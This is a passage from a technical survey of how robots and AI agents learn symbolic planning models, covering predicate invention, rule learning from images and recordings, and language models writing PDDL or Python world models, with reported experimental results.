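The training moves have to come from all over the environment. SIFT's results showed that random walks in Sokoban get stuck. Asai and colleagues avoided this by listing all 23,363 reachable states and sampling from the list, which requires already having a simulator. Towers of Hanoi with four discs and four pegs has only 256 states, yet Latplan rarely solved it. One likely reason is that some features, such as the smallest disc near the top, are rare in the images, so the autoencoder has few examples to learn from.

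Finally, each image must show everything relevant, each action must have a single definite result, and the user must specify the goal completely. The user cannot, for example, ask for just the first three tiles to be in place.

### Symbols for how objects behave

An autoencoder must record everything needed to reconstruct an image, including details that make no difference to any action. A robot that stacks objects needs to know whether something will fit inside a cup, but not exactly what the cup looks like. *DeepSym*, by Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues, therefore trains a network to predict the effects of an action rather than to reconstruct the scene.

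In their simulation, a robot arm pokes objects from the front, side and top, and stacks them. The objects are cups, balls, cubes, and upright and lying cylinders, each in ten sizes. An encoder turns a depth image of an object (which records distances instead of colours) into bits. From only these bits and the action, a second network predicts how far the object will move and how the force on the robot's wrist will change. Objects that behave alike can share the same bits, even if they look different. The encoder has two output bits for single objects, so the five types of object fall into at most four categories.

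Ahmetoglu and colleagues choose the number of bits by adding one at a time until the predictions stop improving. They then freeze this encoder and train another on pairs of objects. Some of the resulting symbols have clear meanings, such as "rollable", "insertable" and "larger than". A decision tree learns to predict the result of stacking from these symbols, and each path through the tree becomes a probabilistic rule in PPDDL. A planner can use the rules to build a tower of a given height.

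DeepSym follows the principle of *From Skills to Symbols* that an agent's symbols should depend on its skills, but it has no proof that its symbols are sufficient. A low prediction error is the only evidence that its categories keep every distinction that matters. The system must also be given its actions and a way to track objects.

In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to a robot that picks up and places blocks. They build on a later version of DeepSym that learns symbols for single objects and for relations between objects, and they add a way to catch bad plans before the robot carries them out. From 160,000 random actions, they train one network restricted to bits, which supplies the rules, and another without this restriction, which predicts positions more accurately (an average error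 of 2 cm instead of 3.3 cm).

The same action in the same symbolic state can have several results, because the symbols leave out details such as the exact position of a block. The system counts how often each result occurred. It then generates 100 ordinary PDDL models, choosing one result for each rule at random in proportion to these counts, and runs a planner on each model. It checks the resulting plans one by one, starting with the most frequent, and uses the more accurate network to predict where the blocks will end up. It accepts the first plan predicted to end within 7 cm of the goal. If no plan meets this threshold, it searches directly over predicted positions, without symbols.

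Using all the recorded results instead of only the most common one raised the success rate of symbolic planning from 62% to 72% on one-action problems and from 22% to 29% on five-action problems. Of the plans that passed the check, 94% worked, and 91% of those that failed it would not have worked. These measured rates are not guarantees, because the checking network learned from the same random actions as the rules.

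The symbols made planning faster, but the robot succeeded about as often with them as with direct search alone. About 60% of the problems needed only symbolic planning, which took 0.006 seconds on average, compared with 0.93 seconds for direct search on the same problems. The other problems took about 6 seconds with or without the symbols. The complete system's success rate fell from 82% on two-action problems to 60% on five-action ones, or from 91% to 72% if the robot could look again and replan after each step. Dogangun and colleagues attribute most of the symbolic planner's failures to rules that were missing because the random actions had never produced the transitions the plans needed.

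### Lifted rules from images

A network can learn rules with variables from images if a person supplies the predicates. ROSAME, a system Xi, Gould and Thiébaux presented in 2024, does this from sequences of images and the actions between them. One network estimates the probability that each fact is true in an image, while ROSAME learns the rules.

For each action and each fact that its parameters can form, there are four possibilities. In the truck domain, at(p, x) could be irrelevant to load(p, t, x), a fact that loading makes true, a precondition that stays true, or a precondition that loading makes false. ROSAME assigns a probability to each. It then predicts the probability that the fact is true after the action:

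after = before × (1 − del) + (1 − before) × add,

where "del" and "add" are the probabilities that the action makes the fact false or true. If the package is at the depot with probability 0.9, and loading deletes this fact with probability 0.8 and never adds it, the prediction is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Training reduces the difference between this number and the estimate from the next image. It also penalises preconditions that appear false before the action. A further term favours keeping a precondition when the data leave it open. SAM makes the same cautious choice, but here it is only one term in a sum, so the result is not provably safe.

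*Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* removes the action labels, so another network infers each action from the states before and after it. The facts, actions and rules are now all inferred, and errors in one can reinforce errors in the others. For example, picking up a block from the table looks much like lifting it off another block. If the network confuses the two actions, the learned rules may fit the wrong labels.

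To prevent this, the system regularly takes three or four traces and solves a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solution is the logically consistent set of facts, actions and rules closest to the networks' guesses. The networks then train on this solution as if it were correct. The solution is guaranteed to be consistent only for those few traces, and consistent rules can still be wrong.

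The system learned from 1,800 traces per domain, each three to nine steps long, and recovered the true rules without error in all six tests. The tests covered Gripper, logistics, the Towers of Hanoi, the 8-puzzle and two visual versions of Blocksworld. Without the correction step, the rules contained ten and four errors in the two versions of Blocksworld, six in Gripper and none in the other three tests.

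However, the system starts with a great deal of information. It receives the predicates, the objects, the name and parameter types of every action, and the complete list of facts for the first and last state of each trace. In the three-step Blocksworld traces, two of the four states therefore come as facts and only two as images. As with Latplan, the images must show everything relevant.

The correct rules would work with any number of blocks, but the image network in these tests covers only the 36 possible facts about five particular blocks. In the harder version of Blocksworld, it classified 97.8% of facts correctly, which leaves an average of 0.8 wrong facts per image. A planner that took its starting state from the network's output could produce a faulty plan even with perfect rules, so the network should be checked separately from the rules.

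The learned action names can also be misleading. The system treats names as arbitrary labels, and the evaluation counts a model as correct if swapping the names of similar actions would make it match the true model. In the published Blocksworld model, the action called `pickup` puts a block down and `putdown` picks one up. Someone has to correct the names before a robot can carry out a plan from this model.

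## How do robots learn relations that carry over to new objects?

A robot can learn relations that carry over to new objects if each relation depends only on properties that all objects of a type have, such as size or position relative to the gripper. The image network in the Blocksworld tests above had only 36 facts about five particular blocks and no relations of this kind. The relations that robots learn usually leave out some of the geometry that determines whether an action works, so most of these systems use a second level of planning to work out the missing geometry.

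### Planning on two levels

In bilevel planning, a program first finds a plan made of symbolic steps and then chooses the exact movements for each step. It needs both levels because facts like on(cup, shelf) do not record whether there is still room on the shelf for a plate. Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, use this procedure:

1. A standard search finds a symbolic plan, such as "pick up block 1, then stack it on block 2".
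2. For each step, a small neural network called a sampler proposes the missing numbers, such as where to grip the block.
3. A simulator computes the result, and the program checks whether the predicates now have the values that the symbolic plan predicts.
4. If they don't, the sampler tries other numbers (up to ten times in most of the tests), and after that the program goes back a step.
5. If nothing works, the search supplies the next symbolic plan.

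In *From Skills to Symbols*, the symbolic model alone had to determine whether a plan would work. Here a faulty symbolic plan wastes only time, because it fails in simulation before the robot moves. A predicate is therefore worth having if it helps the planner find a workable plan sooner, even if the resulting rules describe the world imperfectly. Silver and colleagues require only that a rule's prediction be right for at least one state and one choice of numbers.

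### Inventing predicates from a grammar

Silver and colleagues' program starts with only the predicates that people need to state goals. For stacking blocks, these are on(x, y) and onTable(x). The program builds other candidate predicates from a grammar, a short list of ways to form new predicates. The simplest compare one feature of an object with a threshold. For example, each block has a number that is 1 when the gripper holds the block and 0 otherwise, so "this number is at most 0.5" means the robot is not holding the block. The grammar can also negate a predicate or put "for every" in front of it. Using both, it can express "nothing is on y" as "for every block x, x is not on y".

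Each negation or "for every" adds to a candidate's penalty. The program lists 200 candidates, lowest penalty first, and skips any that has the same values as an earlier one in every recorded state. All the candidates are lifted, meaning they use variables instead of naming specific objects, so they also apply to new blocks.

The program then has to choose a set of candidates. Training samplers and running the full planner for every possible set would take far too long, so it estimates the planning time from demonstrations. For each set, it learns rules and runs only the symbolic search. If a symbolic plan has n steps and the demonstration for the same task has n* steps, the estimated chance that the robot can carry out the symbolic plan is

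(1 − ε) ε^|n − n*|, with ε = 0.00001.

The demonstrations are close to the shortest possible, so a symbolic plan with fewer steps than the demonstration has probably left something out. The estimated time combines the chance that each plan will work with the amount of searching, a fixed time for trying to fill in each plan, and a large penalty if no plan is likely to work.

In an example adapted from Silver and colleagues, block 4 is on block 2, blocks 1 and 3 are free, and the goal is to put block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 3. A demonstration takes six steps.

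| Predicates | Shortest symbolic plan | Steps | Estimated chance | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, onTable | stack 2 on 3, stack 1 on 2 | 2 | 10⁻²⁰ | The robot isn't holding block 2 |
| + holding | pick up 2, stack it on 3, pick up 1, stack it on 2 | 4 | 10⁻¹⁰ | Block 4 is in the way |
| + nothingAbove | pick up 4, pick up 2, stack it on 3, pick up 1, stack it on 2 | 5 | 10⁻⁵ | The gripper can't hold two blocks |
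| + handEmpty | pick up 4, put it on the table, pick up 2, stack it on 3, pick up 1, stack it on 2 | 6 | 0.99999 | Nothing |

The program builds its set in the same way, one predicate at a time. At each step it adds the candidate that lowers the estimated planning time the most, and stops when no candidate lowers it further. Names like "holding" are a reader's interpretation, since the program labels its predicates P1, P2 and so on.

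The program learns the rules (called operators in this literature) by grouping recorded steps that use the same skill and change the same facts, regardless of which objects were involved. The shared changes become the rule's effects, and the program finds the preconditions much as SAM does. Once it has chosen its final set of predicates, it trains a sampler for each rule.

### Planning speed against accurate prediction

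Silver and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments, with 50 new tasks in each and ten seconds of planning per task. They repeated everything ten times. The last four columns give the percentage of tasks solved with different sets of predicates.

| Environment | Objects in training | Objects in tests | Invented | Written by hand | Chosen for accurate prediction | Goal predicates only |
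|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing blocks on targets | 2 blocks | 2 blocks | 99 | 98 | 98 | 40 |
| Stacking blocks | 3–4 blocks | 5–6 blocks | 98 | 99 | 19 | 3 |
| Painting and storing | 2–3 items | 3–4 items | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Using tools | 2 fasteners | 2–3 fasteners | 97 | 100 | 26 | 0 |

The "accurate prediction" column comes from a program that differs only in scoring predicates by how often the learned rules mispredict a recorded step. In block stacking, `on`, `onTable` and `holding` bring that count to zero, so the program never adds `nothingAbove` or `handEmpty`. The demonstrations contain no attempt to pick up a covered block, so a rule that permits it makes no errors on the recorded data. But with that rule, the planner keeps proposing such attempts and runs out of time.

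The planning score can also favour a rule that is false. In the first environment, the program invented the predicate "this block is not on any target" and made it a precondition for picking a block up. The robot can pick up a block that is on a target, but it never needs to in these tasks. With the invented predicates, planning took 6 milliseconds on average, compared with 45 with the handwritten ones. If a later task began with a block on the wrong target, this precondition would keep the planner from moving it.

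The best predicates also depend on the planner. Silver and colleagues repeated the block-stacking experiment with a different method of estimating the distance to the goal, and the program chose a slightly different set of predicates. With this set, the search examined about 120 states per task, compared with 3,900 with the handwritten predicates. In a purely symbolic problem with 36 blocks, the planner found a solution in 12.5 seconds with the invented predicates and none in two hours with the standard ones. With the original method, the invented and handwritten predicates had performed about equally well.

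In the tool environment, some screws fit none of the screwdrivers, and some tools are too large to pick up. The second level matters here because the grammar cannot express all of these constraints. The robot solved 97% of the tasks when the program could try up to 1,000 symbolic plans for each, but 43% when it could try only the first.

These experiments test transfer to slightly larger problems, with at most one or two more blocks, items or fasteners than the largest training tasks. Inventing the predicates is also slow. For block stacking, learning took nearly three hours, compared with under two minutes when the predicates were given. The demonstrations came from a planner that used the handwritten predicates, so anyone without those predicates would need another source of near-optimal demonstrations.

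### Relations from recorded movements

Silver and colleagues' robot has ready-made skills for picking up and placing objects. *From Reals to Logic and Back* (Shah, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) presents LAMP, a system that doesn't need ready-made skills because it invents both the relations and the actions. LAMP learns from recorded movements that give the robot's joint angles and the position and orientation of every object at each moment. Nobody labels the recordings or divides them into actions.

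A gripper picks up cans in many different places, so its position in the room does not reveal when it is holding one. Its position relative to the can, however, is nearly the same every time. LAMP therefore converts each recording to relative positions and looks for small regions that successful solutions keep passing through. It measures how critical a region is by the ratio

f / v,

where f is the fraction of recorded solutions that pass through the region and v is the region's share of the space of relative positions. If 90% of solutions pass through a region that takes up 1% of the space, the ratio is 90. If only 2% pass through another region of the same size, its ratio is 2.

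LAMP keeps the regions with high ratios and fits a bell-shaped probability distribution to each one. Every region defines a relation between two types of object, such as a gripper and a can. The relation is true when the objects' relative position is likely enough under that distribution. LAMP adds a relation for objects that are in none of the regions and another for whether a region has room for one more object. To make a relation true, such as "holding" for a new can, LAMP samples a relative position from the relation's distribution, and a motion planner looks for a path that avoids collisions.

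LAMP treats any change in these relations as an action. For example, a gripper that enters the "holding" region has picked something up, and one that leaves it has put something down. LAMP groups similar changes and finds the preconditions as SAM does. It then removes preconditions that never changed in any recording and do not involve the objects that the action changes. This makes the rules more general, but SAM's proof no longer applies, because a removed precondition might have been a real one.

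LAMP learned an action called `a9` from recordings of a gripper moving wooden planks. The action places one plank parallel to another, and its preconditions include that the gripper is holding the first plank and that the second is already in place. People added the readable names for the relations afterwards, according to the project page, *From the Real World to Logic and Back* (2025).

Shah and colleagues tested LAMP on problems with many more objects than the recordings contained.

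| Task | Recordings | Objects in training | Objects in tests | Success | Average time to work out the movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering items in a café | 500 | 1 | 3–8 | 100% | 658 seconds |
| Building with planks | 50 | 1–2 | 3–24 | 100% | 93 seconds |
| Packing cans in a box | 50 | 1 | 2–4 | 96% | 477 seconds |

A test counted as a success if the system worked out a complete sequence of movements within an hour. Finding the symbolic plan took less than two seconds on average, even though the café plans had 74 steps. In a second experiment with ten tasks per domain, the success rate for packing was 90%, compared with 95% for a planner using a model written by an expert. Increasing the number of plank recordings from ten to twenty raised the share of building tasks LAMP solved from zero to 92%.

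LAMP keeps learning during the tests, so these figures do not measure how well a fixed model transfers. If it finds no symbolic plan, it drops part of the goal at random and tries again. If it cannot work out the movements for a step, a geometry program searches for a relation between the objects that was missing from the recordings. In both cases, LAMP adds the missing relation to its vocabulary and relearns the actions.

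In a later version of the work, Shah and colleagues trained the system on one to three objects, with at most 200 recordings per setting. It then handled 30 planks in simulation and 18 Jenga blocks with a real robot, ten and six times as many as in training. They also report a factor of 20 for the simulated café, but their counts of two objects in training and 20 in the tests give a factor of ten. The final version, *From Real World to Logic and Back* (2025), reports a maximum of 18 times as many objects as in training.

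In all these cases, the relations carry over only to more objects of familiar types. A relative position that means "holding" for a can is little help with a frying pan. The relations also carry over to a different robot if its gripper has a similar shape. LAMP learned a model for building with planks from recordings of a free-floating gripper, and a robot with a jointed arm then used the same model.

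### Predicates that look at images

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, may be able to detect whether a spatula is too greasy to grip, which relative positions cannot show. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model to invent predicates and to determine when they are true. Each predicate is a short Python program. The one for holding(block) first checks the robot's fingers and returns "false" if they are open. Otherwise it crops the camera image to the robot and the block, and sends it to the vision-language model with a statement such as "block 2 is held by the robot", which the model labels true or false. The system prints a number on each object in the image so that the model can distinguish identical blocks. It also supplies the previous action and the previous image, which helps when the robot's arm hides the block.

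The robot learns without demonstrations. It begins with almost empty rules, tries out plans and records which skills succeed and which fail. As in SkillWrapper, the vision-language model then receives examples of both and writes predicates that might explain the difference. Early on, the system may have no successful plans from which to estimate planning time, so it prefers simple sets of predicates whose rules correctly separate successes from failures. Once it has enough successful plans, it switches to Silver and colleagues' planning score.

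Liang and colleagues' rule learner takes the opposite approach to SAM and looks for the simplest preconditions that fit the data, so that the robot keeps trying new actions and can learn from them. A version with a stricter rule learner sometimes did well in training but badly in the tests. In one case, its rule for pouring from the jug required the jug to be in the coffee machine.

In the coffee experiment, the robot had skills for turning, picking up and placing a jug, switching on the machine and pouring. It practised on five tasks with one cup and was tested on tasks that required two or three. It almost always succeeded, about as often as a planner with handwritten predicates. A version without images had trouble telling from positions alone whether the jug was inside the machine, which the robot must know before switching the machine on. Another baseline, in which a vision-language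 model wrote the whole plan directly, often tried to grasp the jug without first turning it the right way.

However, a coffee task counted as solved if any of up to 100 plans worked in simulation, compared with up to eight in the other four environments. A real robot could fail many times, spilling coffee, before it found a plan that worked.

### Testing a language model's guesses against data

UniPred, the system Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, trains a separate network for each predicate on the robot's own demonstrations. This avoids relying on a vision-language model to judge every image, which can lead to mistakes in cluttered scenes. UniPred uses a language model only to guess which skills make a new predicate true and which make it false.

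Suppose the language model guesses that placing a toy in the box makes some predicate true and that wiping the table leaves it unchanged. This guess supplies labels for the recorded images, because the predicate must be false before each placing and true afterwards. UniPred trains a network to predict these labels from the images. If the network cannot learn them, the guess is probably wrong, so the language model receives the training error and guesses again. SIFT makes guesses of the same kind but can test them only against the order of the actions.

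The system in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) also trains networks for its candidate predicates before selecting among them. It does not use a language model to suggest the effects, and Wang and colleagues note that its search is slow in complex domains.

In one of UniPred's test domains, a robot clears toys off a table and then wipes it. The demonstrations always have two toys on the table, the wiper in the box and the robot's hand empty. The tests may have three toys in various places, and the robot may already be holding the wiper. The robot can wipe the table only when no toys are on it, but a STRIPS rule for picking up a toy can't list "the table is clear" as an effect, because this is true only for the last toy. UniPred therefore derives whether the table is clear from facts about individual toys, and uses the result only in preconditions. VisualPredicator does the same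 with such predicates.

Across seven domains, two of them with real robots, UniPred's success rate was two to four times that of methods that rely entirely on pretrained models. It also learned three to four times faster than methods that use only data. The ratio of success rates does not show how reliable the robot is, because a rate that doubled from 20% to 40% would still be low.

Two other systems use pretrained models to reduce the work of finding predicates. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes a small set of predicates based on a recording from the environment. The system keeps those that help the planner find plans similar to successful demonstrations with less searching. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), Athalye, Kumar and colleagues need only a handful of demonstrations, given as image sequences. Their system works out which predicates are true at the start and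 passes them to a PDDL planner. It doesn't need a precise simulator, which makes it easier to use on a real robot but also removes the check that lets Silver and colleagues' program reject a bad plan before the robot moves.

### What people still supply

The four main systems differ in what their designers must supply and in how they detect faulty plans.

| System | What people supply | How it catches a faulty plan |
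|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | Object features, skills, goal predicates, a simulator, 50–200 demonstrations | The simulator tests every step before the robot moves |
| Shah and colleagues | Object types, shapes and exact positions, recorded movements, a motion planner | The motion planner finds no path for some step |
| Liang and colleagues | Object types and features, skills, goal predicates, practice tasks | The robot tries the plan, and it fails |
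| Wang and colleagues | Object types, skills, goal predicates, predicates for fixed properties, a model of how actions change the state, demonstrations | The robot compares new images with the expected facts and can replan |

None of these systems has a proof that its relations will work for more objects. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their way of learning actions is prone to errors and leave guarantees to future work. Silver and colleagues prove only that their rules reproduce every step in the demonstrations. SAM's guarantee does not apply here, because an invented set of predicates may not be enough to state the true rules.

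If the simulator is accurate, every plan that Silver and colleagues' planner returns will work, however poor the predicates are. This guarantee comes from the simulator, not the learned model. As with SAM, a failure to find a plan does not prove that the task is impossible. The planner may have run out of time, or an unlucky series of samples may have led it to abandon the right symbolic plan, which it never retries.

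## Can a language model write the planning model?

A language model can write a working planning model, either from a description of the rules or by trying actions and correcting its mistakes. No method of this kind has a guarantee like SAM's, so how far the planning model can be trusted depends only on the checks it has passed.

One of the two jobs is translation, in which a person who knows the rules describes them in ordinary language and the language model turns the description into PDDL. In the other, nobody states the rules, so the language model has to infer them from what happens when an agent acts.

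### Translating a description into PDDL

A PDDL file can be syntactically correct and still describe the world incorrectly. In *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation*, Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang (2025) therefore measure both syntactic accuracy, the share of problems for which the planner reports no syntax error, and semantic accuracy, the share for which it finds a plan that works in the true domain. Omitting at(t, x) from a load rule causes no syntax error, so only semantic accuracy can reveal the mistake.

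The gap between syntactic and semantic accuracy can be very large. When Kagitha and colleagues restricted the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 to text that fits the PDDL grammar, the syntax errors disappeared, but 98% of the files had semantic errors. The newer Qwen-3 of the same size, without this restriction, reached a semantic accuracy of 7% on block stacking and 57% on logistics. Feeding error messages from the planner and a plan checker back to the model multiplied accuracy by up to 2 on block stacking and up to 1.5 on logistics. Most of the semantic errors the model corrected were missing parameters or wrong preconditions and effects.

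Older results were worse. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, most of them from 2024. Given a domain and a description of a problem, the best model wrote a problem file equivalent to the correct one about 32% of the time. GPT-4o-mini wrote the most files that a planner could read, but was among the worst at writing files equivalent to the correct ones.

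Some of the smaller 2026 models still often write PDDL with invalid syntax. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a system that lets a language model edit its PDDL repeatedly. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the system produced applicable plans for 89.6% of the problems. With GLM 4.7 Flash, only 37.7% of the files had valid syntax, and with Llama 4 Scout only 6.6%, often because the model repeated the same invalid edit until its budget ran out.

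For stronger models, the difficulty depends on how closely the input resembles facts and actions. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026) tests models on planning the chemical reactions that produce a given molecule. No model solved any problem when it had to turn the standard text notation for molecules directly into PDDL. When the work was split into stages, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 solved every problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash was highly accurate on the separate stages but still failed, because a few small errors made the plan impossible.

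Translating only the goal is much easier. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo and Chrpa, 2026) tested six language models on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best translated 96%.

### Repairing a missing precondition

When nobody describes the rules, most systems follow the same loop. The language model proposes a planning model. Then a planner or the language model itself uses the planning model to choose actions, and the agent carries them out. If the outcome differs from the prediction, the language model revises the rules.

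Suppose the truck is at the shop, the package is at the depot, and the goal is at(package1, shop). The language model has written a load rule with the right effects but only one precondition, at(p, x).

1. **Plan.** The planner finds a plan with two steps: load(package1, truck1, depot), then unload(package1, truck1, shop). According to the faulty rule, the package can jump into a truck that is somewhere else.
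2. **Act.** The agent tries to load the package, and nothing happens.
3. **Compare.** The rule predicted in(package1, truck1), but the package is still at the depot.
4. **Repair.** The language model receives the rule, the state and the failed prediction, and adds at(t, x) to the preconditions.
5. **Plan again.** The planner now sends the truck to the depot first. The new plan has four steps and works.

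From this failure alone, VSLAM would also have to consider that loading might require in(p, t), since that fact was false too. A language model can dismiss this immediately because its training text included a lot about trucks. Such background knowledge is the main reason these methods need few interactions. The repair is still a guess, though, because a rule that forbids loading while the truck is at the shop would explain the failure and the later success equally well.

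### PDDL from images and failed actions

*PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) runs this loop in environments that the agent sees through images. It starts with a task in ordinary language and the name and argument types of each action. A language model turns the images into a list of objects, a starting state and a goal, then proposes a plan for the agent to try.

The environment gives no error messages, and often the only sign of failure is that nothing changed. The language model first checks whether it has misread the scene, for example by missing an object. If so, it corrects its description of the scene and leaves the rules alone. Otherwise it guesses which precondition was false, writes an error message saying so, and uses the message to revise the rules. Without these self-written messages, the accuracy of the rules in one environment fell from 91 to 64 on the scale used below.

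PSALM-V does not commit to one version of a rule. It gives each possible precondition and effect a belief between 0 and 1, which starts at 1 when the language model first suggests it. After each later round, the new belief is

0.8 × old belief + 0.2 (if suggested again) − 0.14 (if its opposite is suggested).

A precondition with a belief of 1 therefore stays at 1 if the language model repeats it, falls to 0.8 if the model leaves it out, and falls to 0.66 if the model suggests the opposite. PSALM-V then writes a PDDL file, including each item with a probability equal to its belief, and gives a standard planner 30 seconds to find a plan. The loop ends when a plan reaches the goal.

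Zhu and colleagues tested PSALM-V on household tasks in the ALFRED simulator. The middle column gives the F1 score, out of 100, which combines the share of the written preconditions and effects that are correct with the share of the true ones that the system found.

| Method | Accuracy of rules (F1) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes the rules once | 71 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 writes the rules once | 76 | 0% |
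| Claude 3.7 plans without written rules | none | 37% |
| RoboGPT plans without written rules | none | 60% |
| PSALM-V | 91 | 74% |

Rules that were about three-quarters right were useless, because one wrong rule can spoil every plan that uses it. On a real robot stacking blocks, PSALM-V recovered all the rules after 9.3 actions on average. The robot still met only two-thirds of the goal conditions because it sometimes mishandled the blocks, which a correct planning model cannot prevent.

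Since the loop stops at the first successful plan, mistakes that do not affect that plan can remain. The model may omit a precondition that happened to hold throughout, and PSALM-V has no equivalent of SAM's rule to keep such preconditions.

### Rules written as programs

A language model can also write the rules in an ordinary programming language. WorldCoder, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds a Python program that predicts the next state, revises it when it disagrees with what the agent has seen, and plans by running it. Python can easily express the load limit that defeated SAM and SIFT. In this example, `state` records where each thing is, and a package on board has the truck as its location:

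```python
def load(state, p, t, x):
    on_board = sum(place == t for place in state.values())
    if state[p] == x and state[t] == x and on_board < 10:
        return {**state, p: t}
    return state
```

Since a PDDL planner cannot use this rule, the agent has to search by running the program on one possible action after another.

WorldCoder assumes that each action has one definite result. PoE-World and OneLife drop this assumption by learning probabilistic programs. PoE-World combines many small programs. According to Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) in *Tycho*, OneLife can learn from a single episode without guidance. In *CASSANDRA*, Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026) object that both can only choose among a fixed set of outcomes, which does not suit quantities such as daily sales.

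Their own system, CASSANDRA, writes code for the deterministic part of the world, such as the price of a new oven, and models the rest with a probabilistic graph whose arrows show which variables influence which others. It uses a language model to assess whether each proposed graph makes sense, and searches for one that is both plausible and a good fit to the data. To repair the code, CASSANDRA distinguishes preconditions that are too strict from those that are too loose. It changes one function at a time and keeps a change only if it also improves predictions on a separate set of transitions.

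Lymperopoulos and colleagues tested the graph in a simulated coffee shop over 50 days. An agent using CASSANDRA finished with an average budget of 9,951. It finished with 4,853 when it had no graph and each uncertain variable was predicted separately, and with even less, 1,670, when the graph was found without the language model's advice. The graph found with that advice included a link missing from the written description (satisfied customers bring in more customers on the same day), but also a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk.

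**Hidden facts.** Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, deal with environments where the agent sees only part of the state. Their system, Pinductor, cannot compare a predicted state with the true one, because it never sees the true one. Instead, it runs each candidate program on many guesses about the hidden state and compares the resulting observations with the real ones. A guess gets a weight proportional to

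exp(−d/κ),

where d measures how much the predicted observation differs from the real one and κ sets how forgiving the comparison is. If κ is 1, a prediction at distance 1 counts 37% as much as an exact match. The language model then revises the program to raise its overall score.

Pinductor started with ten recorded episodes per task, which people had chosen to cover the informative situations. It did about as well as an earlier method that had access to the hidden states, and was competitive with neural methods trained on up to 330 times as many episodes. However, people also specified which variables make up a state, such as the agent's position and the object it is carrying.

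**Text environments.** *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) learns programs that model text-based environments, such as simulated homes and online shops. It replays recorded episodes through the program and shows the language model up to 16 of the worst mistakes. The language model then rewrites the program, and PatchWorld accepts the new version only if it makes fewer or less serious errors on episodes set aside for checking.

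Agents that used PatchWorld's programs to look one step ahead succeeded 76.4% of the time on average across seven environments, the best result of any code-based method tested. The programs made their predictions without calling a language model. When Bai and colleagues added a memory of exact phrases from the recordings, the predicted text became more accurate, but the agents chose worse actions. Much of the wording in an observation is the same whatever the agent does, so reproducing it does not help the agent choose.

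### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in 2026, tests whether an agent can work out rules that nobody has told it. The agent sees a coloured grid of 64 by 64 cells and has to discover what its actions do and what the goal is. Each game has several levels. If a typical first-time human player needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for completing it is

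100 × (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115.

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 25. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) presents an early agent that writes a Python model of each game, checks it against past observations, simplifies it and plans with it. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions to find out which parts of this design mattered. The first had to keep only written notes about the rules, though it could still run short scripts. The other three added, in turn, a lasting Python model, instructions to simplify it, and tools for checking that it reproduced every recorded screen exactly.

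| Language model and reasoning effort | Notes only | + Python model | + simplifying | + exact checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not tested | not tested | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not tested | not tested | 98.8 |

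The version with exact checking always scored highest, but it used about two to three times as many tokens as the notes-only version. A Python model without checking was not clearly better than notes. The choice of language model often mattered more than the choice of version. Rodionov ran each combination only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The GPT-5.6 runs also used a slightly updated system.

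Lehmann and colleagues asked when an agent should use such a model. In their system, Tycho, one language model plays the game and can consult a Python model of it. They compared four arrangements with Claude Opus 4.8, again with one run each. The last column shows how often the Python model, when it ran, correctly predicted the next screen.

| Who writes the Python model | Score | Correct predictions |
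|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.1 | none |
| The player | 85.4 | 13.9% |
| A separate builder, when the player asks | 88.5 | 16.2% |
| A separate builder, after every detected error | 83.1 | 88.1% |

Far more accurate predictions did not lead to a higher score. One reason is that a model can predict every movement correctly and still have the wrong goal. In one game, the builder reproduced the observed movements exactly, but no level had ended yet, so the player had to guess the goal. It tried one guess after another and took 314 actions without completing a level.

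Repair worked well in another game. The model had predicted that the player could safely enter a patrolling enemy's cell because the enemy would move away. The move was actually safe because touching the enemy from the side destroyed it. The builder added this rule, and the new model reproduced all 168 recorded transitions that the system checked. A search through 33 states then found a 12-step route that completed the level.

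Newer models score too high on the public games for the games to distinguish between these arrangements. In an updated test with GPT-6.2 and recent Claude models, Lehmann and colleagues found average scores of at least 98.68 in every condition. The GPT-6.2 models still used fewer actions with a Python model. The Claude models, which did not build a Python model unprompted, used fewer actions with automatic repair. GPT-6.2 Sol reached a perfect score for about $31. Less than four months earlier, a perfect score with Claude Opus 5 had cost $2,986.

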